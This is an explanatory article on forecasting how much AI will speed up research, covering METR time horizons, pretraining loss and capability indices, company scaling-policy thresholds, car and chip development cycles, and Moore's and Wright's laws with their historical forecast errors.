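# Forecasting how much AI will speed up research and engineering from past rates of technological change

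## What is being forecast, and in which quantities

To estimate how much artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up research and engineering, forecasters often start with historical measurements, such as how fast a technology improved, how quickly one generation of a product replaced the last, or how long a new tool took to raise the output of the firms that bought it. They then extrapolate from that figure, with some adjustment for what AI adds. The best-known rate of this kind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many recent forecasts concern AI research in particular, because AI is both the product of that research and a tool for doing more of it.

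Economists of innovation developed many of the methods, mostly for industries unrelated to AI. Several organisations now apply them to AI. METR, a nonprofit, tests what AI systems can do on their own. Epoch AI, a research institute, gathers data on models, computing power and test results. Forethought, a research group, studies how progress might unfold once AI does the research. The AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts, the best known of which is the scenario *AI 2027*. AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish figures on their own pace.

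### Level, rate and acceleration

A forecast can address the level, rate or acceleration of AI progress. The level is how good AI will be on a given date, and the rate is how fast it improves. Acceleration is how much that rate increases because AI does part of the research. A hypothetical test score, measured once a year, illustrates the difference.

| Year | Score (level) | Growth over the year (rate) | Acceleration factor, against years 1 to 3 |
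|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | |
| 1 | 2 | ×2, one doubling | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | ×2, one doubling | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | ×2, one doubling | 1 |
| 4 | 32 | ×4, two doublings | 2 |
| 5 | 128 | ×4, two doublings | 2 |

In the first three years the score gains 1 point, then 2, then 4. The score doubles every year, so the rate is constant, although people often call this acceleration because the line bends upwards on an ordinary graph. The rate rises in year 4, when the score doubles twice. The acceleration factor, which is the current rate divided by an earlier one, is then 2.

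If the pace of progress doubles and is still double the old rate in year 5, it has stepped up once and then held. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) calls the step from the last human-driven pace to the first AI-driven pace an "initial speed-up". It uses "acceleration" for a pace that keeps rising, so that each increment of capability arrives sooner than the one before. Ten years of progress at the old rate would take five years if the pace doubled once, and two and a half if it doubled immediately and then again every year.

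Forecasters usually state a growth rate as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate. A quantity with a doubling time of T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. A doubling time of seven months gives about 1.7 doublings a year and a factor of about 3.3. Four months gives three doublings and a factor of 8, and three and a half months gives a factor of about 10.8. Halving the doubling time doubles the growth rate but squares the annual factor (3.28 × 3.28 is about 10.8), so a drop from seven months to three and a half can be reported either as growth becoming "twice as fast" or as growth going "from 3.3 times to 10.8 times a year".

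Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines double the rate of progress as making two years of baseline progress in one year. Its example starts with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. Double that rate is a gain of about 81 times in one year, not 18, because the two ninefold gains multiply. This quantity is close to what METR calls effective compute, which is how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a later model using the earlier model's algorithms.

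Real forecasts come in all three kinds. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, revisits a forecast of a level. In January 2026 the best model that METR had measured succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 in case the trend had steepened. By early March the estimate for a newer model was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Despite that wide interval, Cotra already judged the January forecast much too conservative.

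Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, extrapolates from the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which has been doubling about every four months and used to double every seven. If the four-month rate holds, the company expects that in 2027 AI systems will manage tasks that take a skilled person weeks.

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, about the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Respondents gave the probability that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as large a relative increase in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. With eighteen respondents, the survey is only a rough measure of opinion in 2025.

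### The systems, and how developers train them

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and predicts what comes next. On its own it only produces text. An AI agent is a language model inside another program, often called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools, such as a command line for running code, and feeds the results back to it so that it can work through a task in many steps. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to set the model's numbers.

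Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts a very large body of text well. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and treats most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, but notes that it is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research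 direction. Choosing directions is a large part of research, so a rate measured on checkable tasks may not carry over to research as a whole.

### Three measures of AI progress

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent several times on each task, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models, and found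 that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though many readers assume it is how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may also fail at shorter tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who already knows the code.

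The measure becomes less reliable as models improve, because long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. METR's January 2026 revision included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In May it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the set.

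The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This means a constant doubling time can hide a changing pace of underlying improvement.

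Critics object that the tasks are too clean to represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks (standard tests) with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work done inside the companies. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that this gap is widening, which would mean that benchmarks overstate the horizon's growth rate as well as its length, whereas a constant gap would affect only the length.

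Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models, all tested on the same body of OpenAI's own code, which was kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the best later models. If these are natural logarithms per token (a word or piece of a word), which is the usual convention, then the typical probability the model gave to the token that came next rose from about 37% to 40% and then above 45%. Measuring pretraining loss doesn't require timing humans, and models have not yet reached a limit on it. However, it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning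 and longer reasoning after pretraining, which have been a large share of recent progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI links 41 of them. When the same models have been tested on two benchmarks, their results show which is harder, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on harder benchmarks. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI makes a score interpretable by converting it into the expected result on each benchmark. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

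An acceleration factor applies only to the measure it was calculated from. For time horizons it compares doublings per year, for the ECI it compares points gained per year, and for pretraining loss it compares the size of the yearly fall. Cotra and Denain found a roughly sevenfold change in the rate at which OpenAI's pretraining loss fell, but this does not mean that OpenAI's models are gaining useful skills seven times as fast, because nobody knows how much research ability a given fall in loss adds.

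### Why an acceleration factor matters outside forecasting

Companies have begun to write such factors into their safety rules. In Anthropic's policy, one threshold for stronger safeguards is "dramatic acceleration". The company considers it met when it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has ever sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Applying the rule therefore requires an estimate of a historical rate, and a forecast can trigger it before any doubling is observed.

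Anthropic has already declared the threshold met, in a stock-market filing of November 10, 2026, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based the declaration on what it expects from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A few days earlier, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) had argued that the company was already past the threshold.

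The threshold concerns the pace of progress rather than the productivity of staff. An earlier wording allowed both readings, and in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the pace. Productivity can rise much more than the pace does. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in a March survey its research staff put their own output at about four times what it would be without AI. Anthropic considers the first figure an overstatement of productivity and the second probably somewhat high. Even if both were accurate, progress would not be eight or four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and people still have to review the code. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) stresses that progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than employees who are 1.7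 times as productive.

Proposals to slow AI down also need such metrics. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out principles for legislation on the most advanced models. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures to give developers a common yardstick for any joint effort to slow AI down.

### From a past rate to a visible gain

A forecast of acceleration from historical data links five quantities: the past rate of progress, the research effort behind it, the effect of AI tools on that effort, the new rate, and the gain visible outside the laboratory. Suppose, for example, that a technology's performance doubled twice a year while cumulative research effort doubled once a year. Each doubling of effort then produced two doublings of performance, so the returns to research, which growth models call r, were 2. Now suppose AI tools add enough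 useful work that cumulative effort doubles every eight months. If r stays at 2, performance doubles three times a year, and the acceleration factor is 1.5. Buyers may not see the gain for some time, and it may not appear in economic statistics, because firms still have to turn the better technology into products and learn to use them.

The step from tools to effort is the hardest to estimate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, which is mostly part of designing and running experiments. A model's score can therefore rise quickly while its effect on the whole research process stays small, or at least unknown.

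Human effort produced the historical rates, and AI changes that input in a way that better data on the past cannot correct for. In the past, people had the ideas, and laboratories grew by hiring and training more people. With AI, a company can run many copies of a researcher at once, at any hour, for as long as it has the computing power. Each improvement in the model improves every copy, including improvements the copies make themselves. The record of chips and engines does not contain this feedback loop at full strength. In March 2025, Forethought wrote that humans still did almost all of the thinking that went into improving AI.

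Whether past rates of progress still help forecasters depends on how closely AI labour substitutes for human labour. If it is a close substitute, the historical relation between effort and progress may still hold even though the historical rate does not, and a forecaster can apply that relation to the larger effort. If AI does some parts of the work very well and others badly, adding more AI is not equivalent to adding researchers, and even that relation may fail.

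## Measuring how long a generation takes

Technological turnover is the replacement of one generation of a product, tool or design by the next. Forecasters often use it as a rough gauge of engineering speed. If a new generation used to take four years and now takes two, engineers may be working twice as fast, but that depends on what the forecaster timed.

### Four yardsticks

Development time runs from the start of a design to its launch. It comes closest to what people mean by the speed of engineering, but measuring it requires a start date, which companies seldom publish. Companies also disagree about whether a project begins when someone first works on the concept, when managers approve the styling, or when engineers start on detailed drawings.

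The release interval is the time between successive launches in the same product line. It is common in discussions of AI because anyone can compile it from press releases. It doesn't measure how many projects a company runs at once or how much better each product is than the last.

Time on sale runs from a product's introduction to its withdrawal. It depends on demand and pricing as much as on engineering, since a firm may keep an old model for years as its cheap option. Recent products will also seem to have shorter lives unless the analyst accounts for those still on sale. Suppose an analyst in 1992 averages the lifetimes of all the computers withdrawn so far. No computer introduced in 1990 can have lasted more than two years in that sample, because the longer-lived ones are still on sale.

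The median age of the patents that a new patent cites is sometimes called technology cycle time. It is meant to show how quickly inventors build on one another's work. If a patent cites five earlier ones that are 2, 3, 4, 9 and 20 years old, the median is 4 years. A low median suggests that recent inventions matter most in that field. But the median also falls when the number of patents grows quickly, because there are more recent ones to cite. It also leaves out work that inventors publish without patenting or keep secret, so it is a poor measure for AI models.

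### Do products really live shorter lives?

In the 1990s, managers and journalists widely believed that product life cycles were shrinking. Barry Bayus, a marketing scholar, questioned this in *Are Product Life Cycles Really Getting Shorter?* (1994). He then tested it on desktop personal computers, where turnover seemed especially fast. *An Analysis of Product Lifetimes in a Technologically Dynamic Industry* (1998) measured the time from introduction to withdrawal for models launched between 1974 and 1992, and analyzed these lifetimes at several levels of the market.

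PC lifetimes had not shortened, either for individual models or for the technologies they used, and manufacturers had not systematically cut the lives of products within their own lines. In *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998), a summary from INFORMS, the professional society that published the study, Bayus attributes part of the confusion to observers defining "product" differently. One person may mean a particular model, and another may mean all machines built on one processor.

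The study covers one industry and stops in 1992, so product lives may have become shorter elsewhere or later. It does show that a technology can improve quickly without its product lives shrinking. Personal computers became vastly more powerful over the eighteen years studied, but a forecaster who looked only at how long products stayed on sale would have seen almost no sign of it.

### Forty years of car development times

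The car industry has the best long record of development time, thanks to a research programme that began at Harvard in 1985. For *Product Development in the World Auto Industry*, Clark, Chew and Fujimoto (1987) collected data on 29 projects at 20 companies. The projects were new models or major redesigns that reached the market between 1980 and 1987. They measured development time from when a company began organised work on the product concept to market launch.

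| Region | Projects | Average development time (months) | Range (months) | Engineering hours (millions) | Hours adjusted for suppliers and reused parts (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 12 | 42.6 | 35–51 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| United States | 6 | 61.9 | 50–77 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Europe | 11 | 62.6 | 46–97 | 3.6 | 6.4 |

The Japanese projects took about two-thirds of the time and one-third of the company engineering hours. Some of that difference arose because Japanese firms left more engineering to their suppliers, whose hours were not in the raw count. But Japanese firms also designed a larger share of parts from scratch, which added to their hours. After Clark and colleagues scaled every project up to a complete car designed in-house from new parts, the American total fell from three times the Japanese total to 1.8 times. The raw gap in calendar time was more than a year and a half.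 All of these figures probably make the industry look better than it was, because each company chose which project to submit and tended to choose a successful one.

A project's hours of work and its length in months can change by different amounts because tasks overlap. Every project has a critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the earliest possible finish. A week's delay on that path delays the launch by a week, but delays elsewhere may not affect it. Likewise, a tool can save thousands of hours of engineering without bringing the launch forward if those hours are off the critical path.

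How long a generation takes, and whether that time is shrinking, also depends on which event counts as the start. Nobeoka and Fujimoto (2004), in *Organizational Capabilities of Product Development*, extended the Harvard data to 74 projects with launches up to 1998. They adjusted each one to a standard project, defined as a compact car with two body types, 70% new parts and 70% of the design done in-house. From first concept to launch, the Japanese average stayed between 45 and 50 months for two decades. The time from styling approval to launch, however, fell steeply during the 1990s, with a cluster of Japanese projects at around 20 months. Car makers wanted to settle the styling as late as possible so that it would match current taste, and they became much faster at making the dies that press body panels.

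Short trends in this record have also reversed. Ellison, Clark and colleagues (1995) found in *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry* that American and European firms had significantly narrowed the gap with Japanese firms. American development times were briefly shorter than Japanese ones in the early 1990s, but they were back above 55 months by the end of the decade.

According to The Straits Times' *Japanese carmakers to cut development times to counter Chinese rivals* (2026), Toyota, Honda, Nissan and their Japanese competitors typically spend four to five years developing a new model, which is no faster than in the 1980s. The comparison is loose because news reports don't specify when development is counted as starting. A car now also contains far more electronics and must pass stricter tests. The average number of prototypes per project had already risen from 83 in the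 first half of the 1990s to 188 in the second, as safety and environmental standards tightened. Engineers may have become considerably more productive and used the gain to develop a more demanding product.

Chinese companies have become much faster. They now take less than two years to develop a new car according to the same newspaper, and about two years according to Carscoops' *Chinese Brands Got So Fast At Developing New Cars* (2026). Foreign firms have managed similar times by working in China or with Chinese partners. Renault developed an electric Twingo there in 21 months, and Volkswagen developed an SUV with the Chinese firm Xpeng in 24. Shared platforms, reused components, simulation and parallel work account for much of the speed. The Straits Times reports that Nissan plans to spend 37 months developing one new SUV and then 30 months on each model derived from it. The derived models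 take less time partly because they require fewer changes.

Some of the remaining time is hard to compress. Gasgoo's *Building a Car in 12 Months?* (2026) puts the fastest Chinese development cycles at around 18 months, with some companies aiming for 12. In October 2026 Chinese regulators proposed that every new model undergo at least 30,000 kilometres of reliability testing and at least a year of environmental testing, across two winters and a summer. The draft accepts climate chambers and off-season tests where the results are as good as those from real roads, but still requires real vehicles for conditions that are difficult to reproduce. Wang Xianbin of Gasgoo's research institute warned that once a late project has cut everything else, "the only knife left to use is on verification". Development time alone therefore can't distinguish faster engineering from less testing.

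### Several teams at once

Imagine a company with four design teams, each of which needs four years to finish a product. If the teams start a year apart, the company launches one product every year. A customer sees an annual cycle, although no product took less than four years. The relation is:

projects under way = launches per year × development time

Queueing theorists call this Little's law. It holds on average as long as the number of projects stays roughly steady.

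| Teams | Development time | Launches per year | Release interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 years | 1 | 12 months |
| 8 | 4 years | 2 | 6 months |
| 4 | 2 years | 2 | 6 months |

Suppose the release interval then falls from twelve months to six. The company may have hired four more teams that work at the old speed, or its original teams may have become twice as fast. The launch dates would be the same in both cases, but the difference matters for forecasting what AI adds to engineering, because only in the second case do teams finish the same work in less time.

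The number of teams also affects how quickly a company can learn. In the four-team company, work on the year 8 product began in year 4, before customers had tried the products of years 5, 6 and 7. Its designers can apply some lessons from those products, but they have already made their basic choices. If each generation helps build the next, as in forecasts of AI that improves AI, the speed of that feedback loop depends on how soon a finished product can influence a new one, which can take longer than the year between launches.

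*China's New-Car Development Cut from Five Years to Two* (Seol, 2026), a Korean report, gives 165 new models in China for the first half of 2026, against fewer than 90 in the first half of 2016. Average development time fell from about five years, in the era of combustion engines, to about two. Doubling the half-year counts gives up to 180 launches a year in 2016 and 330 in 2026. Multiplying these by development time implies up to 900 projects under way in 2016 (180 × 5) and about 660 in 2026 (330 × 2). So the industry may be launching almost twice as many cars from fewer simultaneous projects. If so, development has sped up, and the increase in launches is not merely the result of a larger workforce. The estimate is fragile because it assumes a steady state, and the market was not in one. The model count is also open to dispute. A Carscoops headline refers to 542 models in five months, more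 than three times the half-year figure, presumably because it includes versions that the lower count does not.

### Processors and AI chips

For years, Intel had design teams in Haifa, Israel, and Hillsboro, Oregon, working in parallel and taking turns producing major new processor architectures, the basic plans of a processor's circuits. Haifa led the designs released in 2006, 2011 and 2015, and Hillsboro led those released in 2008 and 2013. Intel therefore released a new architecture roughly every two years, although each team had more than four years between its own releases.

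From 2007 Intel promoted this schedule as "tick-tock". One year it moved an existing architecture to a manufacturing process with smaller transistors, and the next it introduced a new architecture on that process, so each kind of change came about every two years. The schedule broke down with the 14-nanometre process, which reached the market in 2014. Intel acknowledged in early 2016 that it would use its processes for longer, and processors made on the next process, 10-nanometre, did not ship in volume until 2019, five years after the first 14-nanometre ones.

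In the meantime, Intel's desktop processors moved from the sixth "generation" in 2015 to the tenth in 2020, all on refined versions of the 14-nanometre process and with essentially the same core design. Counting Intel's generation numbers therefore gives a steady cycle of about a year, even though the cycle for manufacturing processes stretched from two years to five. Process names can also change independently of the technology. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10-nanometre process "Intel 7".

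Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for training AI, moved in the other direction. It presented its Volta data-centre chip in May 2017, Ampere in May 2020, Hopper in March 2022 and Blackwell in March 2024, at intervals of 36, 22 and 24 months. In 2024 the company announced a yearly schedule, with Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026. However, Blackwell Ultra is an enhanced Blackwell with more memory, and the interval between the new architectures, Blackwell and Rubin, is still about two years. A forecaster could report that Nvidia's pace has doubled or that it has hardly changed, depending on whether Blackwell Ultra counts as a generation.

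### Release intervals at the leading AI developers

AI developers number their models as they like, release some to selected customers first, and sometimes update a model without changing its name. The table below lists the main launches by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from March 2023 to early April 2026, and in October and November 2026. It leaves out smaller and specialised models; including them would shorten every interval. Most dates come from the companies' announcements, such as *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) for Google's launch on 18 November. The dates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are those on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported results.

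| Period | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | GPT-4 (14 March) | | Claude (14 March) |
| July–December 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (6 November) | Gemini 1.0 (6 December) | Claude 2 (11 July), Claude 2.1 (21 November) |
| January–June 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 February) | Claude 3 (4 March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June) |
| July–December 2024 | o1-preview (12 September), o1 (5 December) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 December) | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22 October) |
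| January–June 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude 4 (22 May) |
| July–December 2025 | GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) | Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November) |
| January–early April 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 March) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February), Mythos Preview (7 April) |
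| October–November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | Gemini 4 Carbon (28 October), Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) |

Launches have become more frequent. Anthropic's average interval between launches was about 119 days from March 2023 to February 2025, and about 68 days from then until April 2026. OpenAI's average was about six months up to September 2024, and about two and a half months from then until March 2026. Google's was nearly six months over the launches from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 3 Pro. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had launched four models in seven weeks.

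Counting only whole version numbers as generations gives a different picture. Google took twelve months to get from Gemini 1 to Gemini 2, eleven more to Gemini 3 and at most another eleven to Gemini 4. Anthropic took four months to get from Claude to Claude 2, eight more to Claude 3 and nearly fifteen to Claude 4, so its cycle lengthened while its launches became more frequent. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and at most about 15 from GPT-5 to GPT-6. As with Bayus's computers, whether the cycle has shortened depends largely on how one defines the product.

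Improvement from one model to the next is also very uneven. Gemini 4 Carbon, released in October, scored nine points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Neon followed three weeks later and scored 61, one point above Carbon, but only at its highest effort setting, which lets the model do more work on each task. At the setting used for Carbon's score, Neon only equalled Carbon. Neon improved more in cost and speed, with Artificial Analysis measuring about 17% less cost and 40% less time per task at the highest setting. Neon therefore counts as a real advance in a forecast of how many tasks a laboratory can afford to run, but as almost nothing in a forecast of capability.

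Anthropic's launches in early 2026 brought a much larger gain over a short interval. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 arrived less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos represented about six months of progress at the previous rate. But the extra progress may have come from extra resources. Mythos cost users about five times as much, which suggested to Todd that the model was about five times larger and had used an unusual amount of training compute. A company that can make such a jump once may not be able to repeat it every two months.

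Launch dates are an even poorer guide to how long a model takes to develop. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after safety testing and further refinement. Those seven months do not include the time spent designing and training it. When four models appear in seven weeks, their development must overlap, or some of them must be revisions of a shared base model, or both. The interval between releases can also change by weeks or months depending on whether the analyst counts the first restricted release or general availability. Mythos Preview went only to selected organisations in April 2026, and Carbon was also open only to selected users at first.

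Delays also distort the intervals. Suppose a company plans a launch every twelve months and one product is three months late. If the next one arrives on schedule, the intervals are fifteen months and then nine. The cycle would appear to have shortened by 40%, although the company had only made up lost time. Nobeoka and Fujimoto preferred engineering hours to development time as a measure of a firm's ability because, they note, American car makers sometimes postponed launches because of the market, their finances or labour relations.

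### What has to go with the date

A forecast based on cycle length also needs to account for how much each generation improves on the last. Suppose one developer launches a model every year that is four times as good as its predecessor, on some agreed measure, while another launches a model every three months that is 1.3 times as good. The second developer improves by a factor of about 2.9 in a year (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), so it progresses more slowly despite launching four times as often. Doubling times, such as METR's for the time horizon, avoid this problem because they measure how long a given gain takes, regardless of how many models companies release.

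The time a generation takes does not measure the effort behind the gain. For cars, that effort is engineering hours, including those of suppliers. Clark and colleagues found that the gap between American and Japanese carmakers narrowed when they counted suppliers' hours. For AI, effort also includes the computing power used for experiments and training. If a developer doubles both its staff and its computing power, and its models then improve faster, the faster improvement is not evidence that AI tools have made the research more efficient.

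Measuring a generation in calendar time requires a stated start and finish, and preferably dates for the stages in between. The intermediate dates show whether time was saved in design, testing or the wait before launch, and which stages stayed the same length while others shrank. For example, a car project might get faster overall but still need a year of weather testing. Public records of AI models include launch dates and test scores, but only scattered information about when work began or how much labour and computing power it took.

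## Extending a historical rate into the future, and the size of the error

The simplest forecast is that a technology's past doubling time or annual growth rate will not change. Researchers have tested that forecast on dozens of technologies, from beer to transistors. They mostly use inflation-adjusted cost per unit, because it is one of the few measures that such different products share.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

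In its general form, Moore's law holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B × e^(−μt)

In this formula, t is time in years, B is the cost at the start and μ is the rate of improvement. For a measure that rises, such as performance, the minus sign disappears. The doubling of transistor counts every two years corresponds to a μ of about 0.35, or growth of about 41% a year.

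Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacturing. It ties cost to experience instead of time:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, the number of units ever made, and B is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

Under Moore's law, progress depends only on how much time passes, whereas under Wright's law it depends on the amount of activity, so people can speed it up by doing more. The difference matters for AI because extra research labour increases activity, which would speed up progress only under Wright's law.

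The data seldom distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. If cumulative production x grows at a constant rate g, then x = A × e^(gt), and Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with μ = wg. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for solar panels that fit this relationship almost exactly. Cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318 a year and the price fell at 0.121, which implies a w of 0.38, the same as their direct estimate. The data support equally well the statements that each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by 23% and that the price fell by about 11% a year.

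Erratic production doesn't help much, because cumulative production is a running total, which evens out good and bad years. For magnesium, the standard deviation of the yearly growth rate was 0.63 for production, compared with only 0.21 for cumulative production.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth of production changes. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a sudden rise in the growth of solar production, after which prices would fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law. The paper's data contained too few such episodes to decide between the laws, and other evidence is mixed. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War that attributed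 the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a time trend. The same paper also cites research on technologies that improved exponentially even though the number of patents behind them did not grow exponentially, which favours Moore's law.

### Testing the laws on past data

Nagy and colleagues compared the laws by hindcasting, which means fitting a law only to data from before a chosen past year, forecasting the later years and checking the forecasts against what happened. They did this for 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. Wright's law performed best, with Moore's law close behind. But the test made Wright's law somewhat easier to use than it would be in practice, because the law forecasts cost at a given level of production, and a real forecaster would have to predict production too.

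Nagy and colleagues measured forecast errors in powers of ten and found that the square root of the error started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 a year. This means a forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Some technologies were much harder to predict. From data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

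In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) averaged the last five yearly changes in a technology's cost and projected that average forward from the latest cost. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead. Although each forecast used only six years of data, the errors grew with the forecasting horizon much as a simple statistical model implied. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast only at horizons beyond eleven years, where the data are thin.

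Neither collection is a random sample of technologies. Nagy and colleagues used the technologies they could find that had at least ten unbroken years of price and production data, measured in a unit that kept its meaning. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize, petrol and nuclear electricity. They applied that test to each complete series, so the hypothetical forecaster in their exercise knew in advance that the technology would improve. The remaining 53 include 39 chemicals and metals, many with data from a book published in 1972, and four kinds of electronic hardware, but no software.

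Most of this work on forecast errors comes from researchers linked to the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress*, a chapter in SFI Press' *The Economy as an Evolving Complex System IV* (2026), brings together the institute's time-series models from the last decade.

### Where the error comes from

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. If K is 0.15, cost in a typical year ends up about 15% above or below where the drift alone would have put it. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the technology continues from its new, worse position instead of returning to the old trend line.

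Suppose a forecaster has seen m yearly changes and wants to forecast τ years ahead. Nobody can observe the drift directly, so the forecaster estimates it with the average of the m changes. The forecast can be wrong because of future shocks and because the average differs from the true drift.

The future shocks are the simpler part. There are τ of them, each with variance K², so together they contribute τK². The average of m past changes misses the true drift by a random amount with variance K²/m. The forecast repeats that mistake in each of the τ years, which multiplies the mistake by τ and its variance by τ², giving τ²K²/m. Since past and future shocks are independent in this model, the variances add:

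variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With five past changes and a five-year horizon, the variance of the forecast error is 10K². With twenty past changes it is 6.25K², and with an unlimited record it would still be 5K². The fifteen extra years of history reduce the standard deviation only from 3.2K to 2.5K. They help more at a twenty-year horizon, where they reduce the variance from 100K² to 40K².

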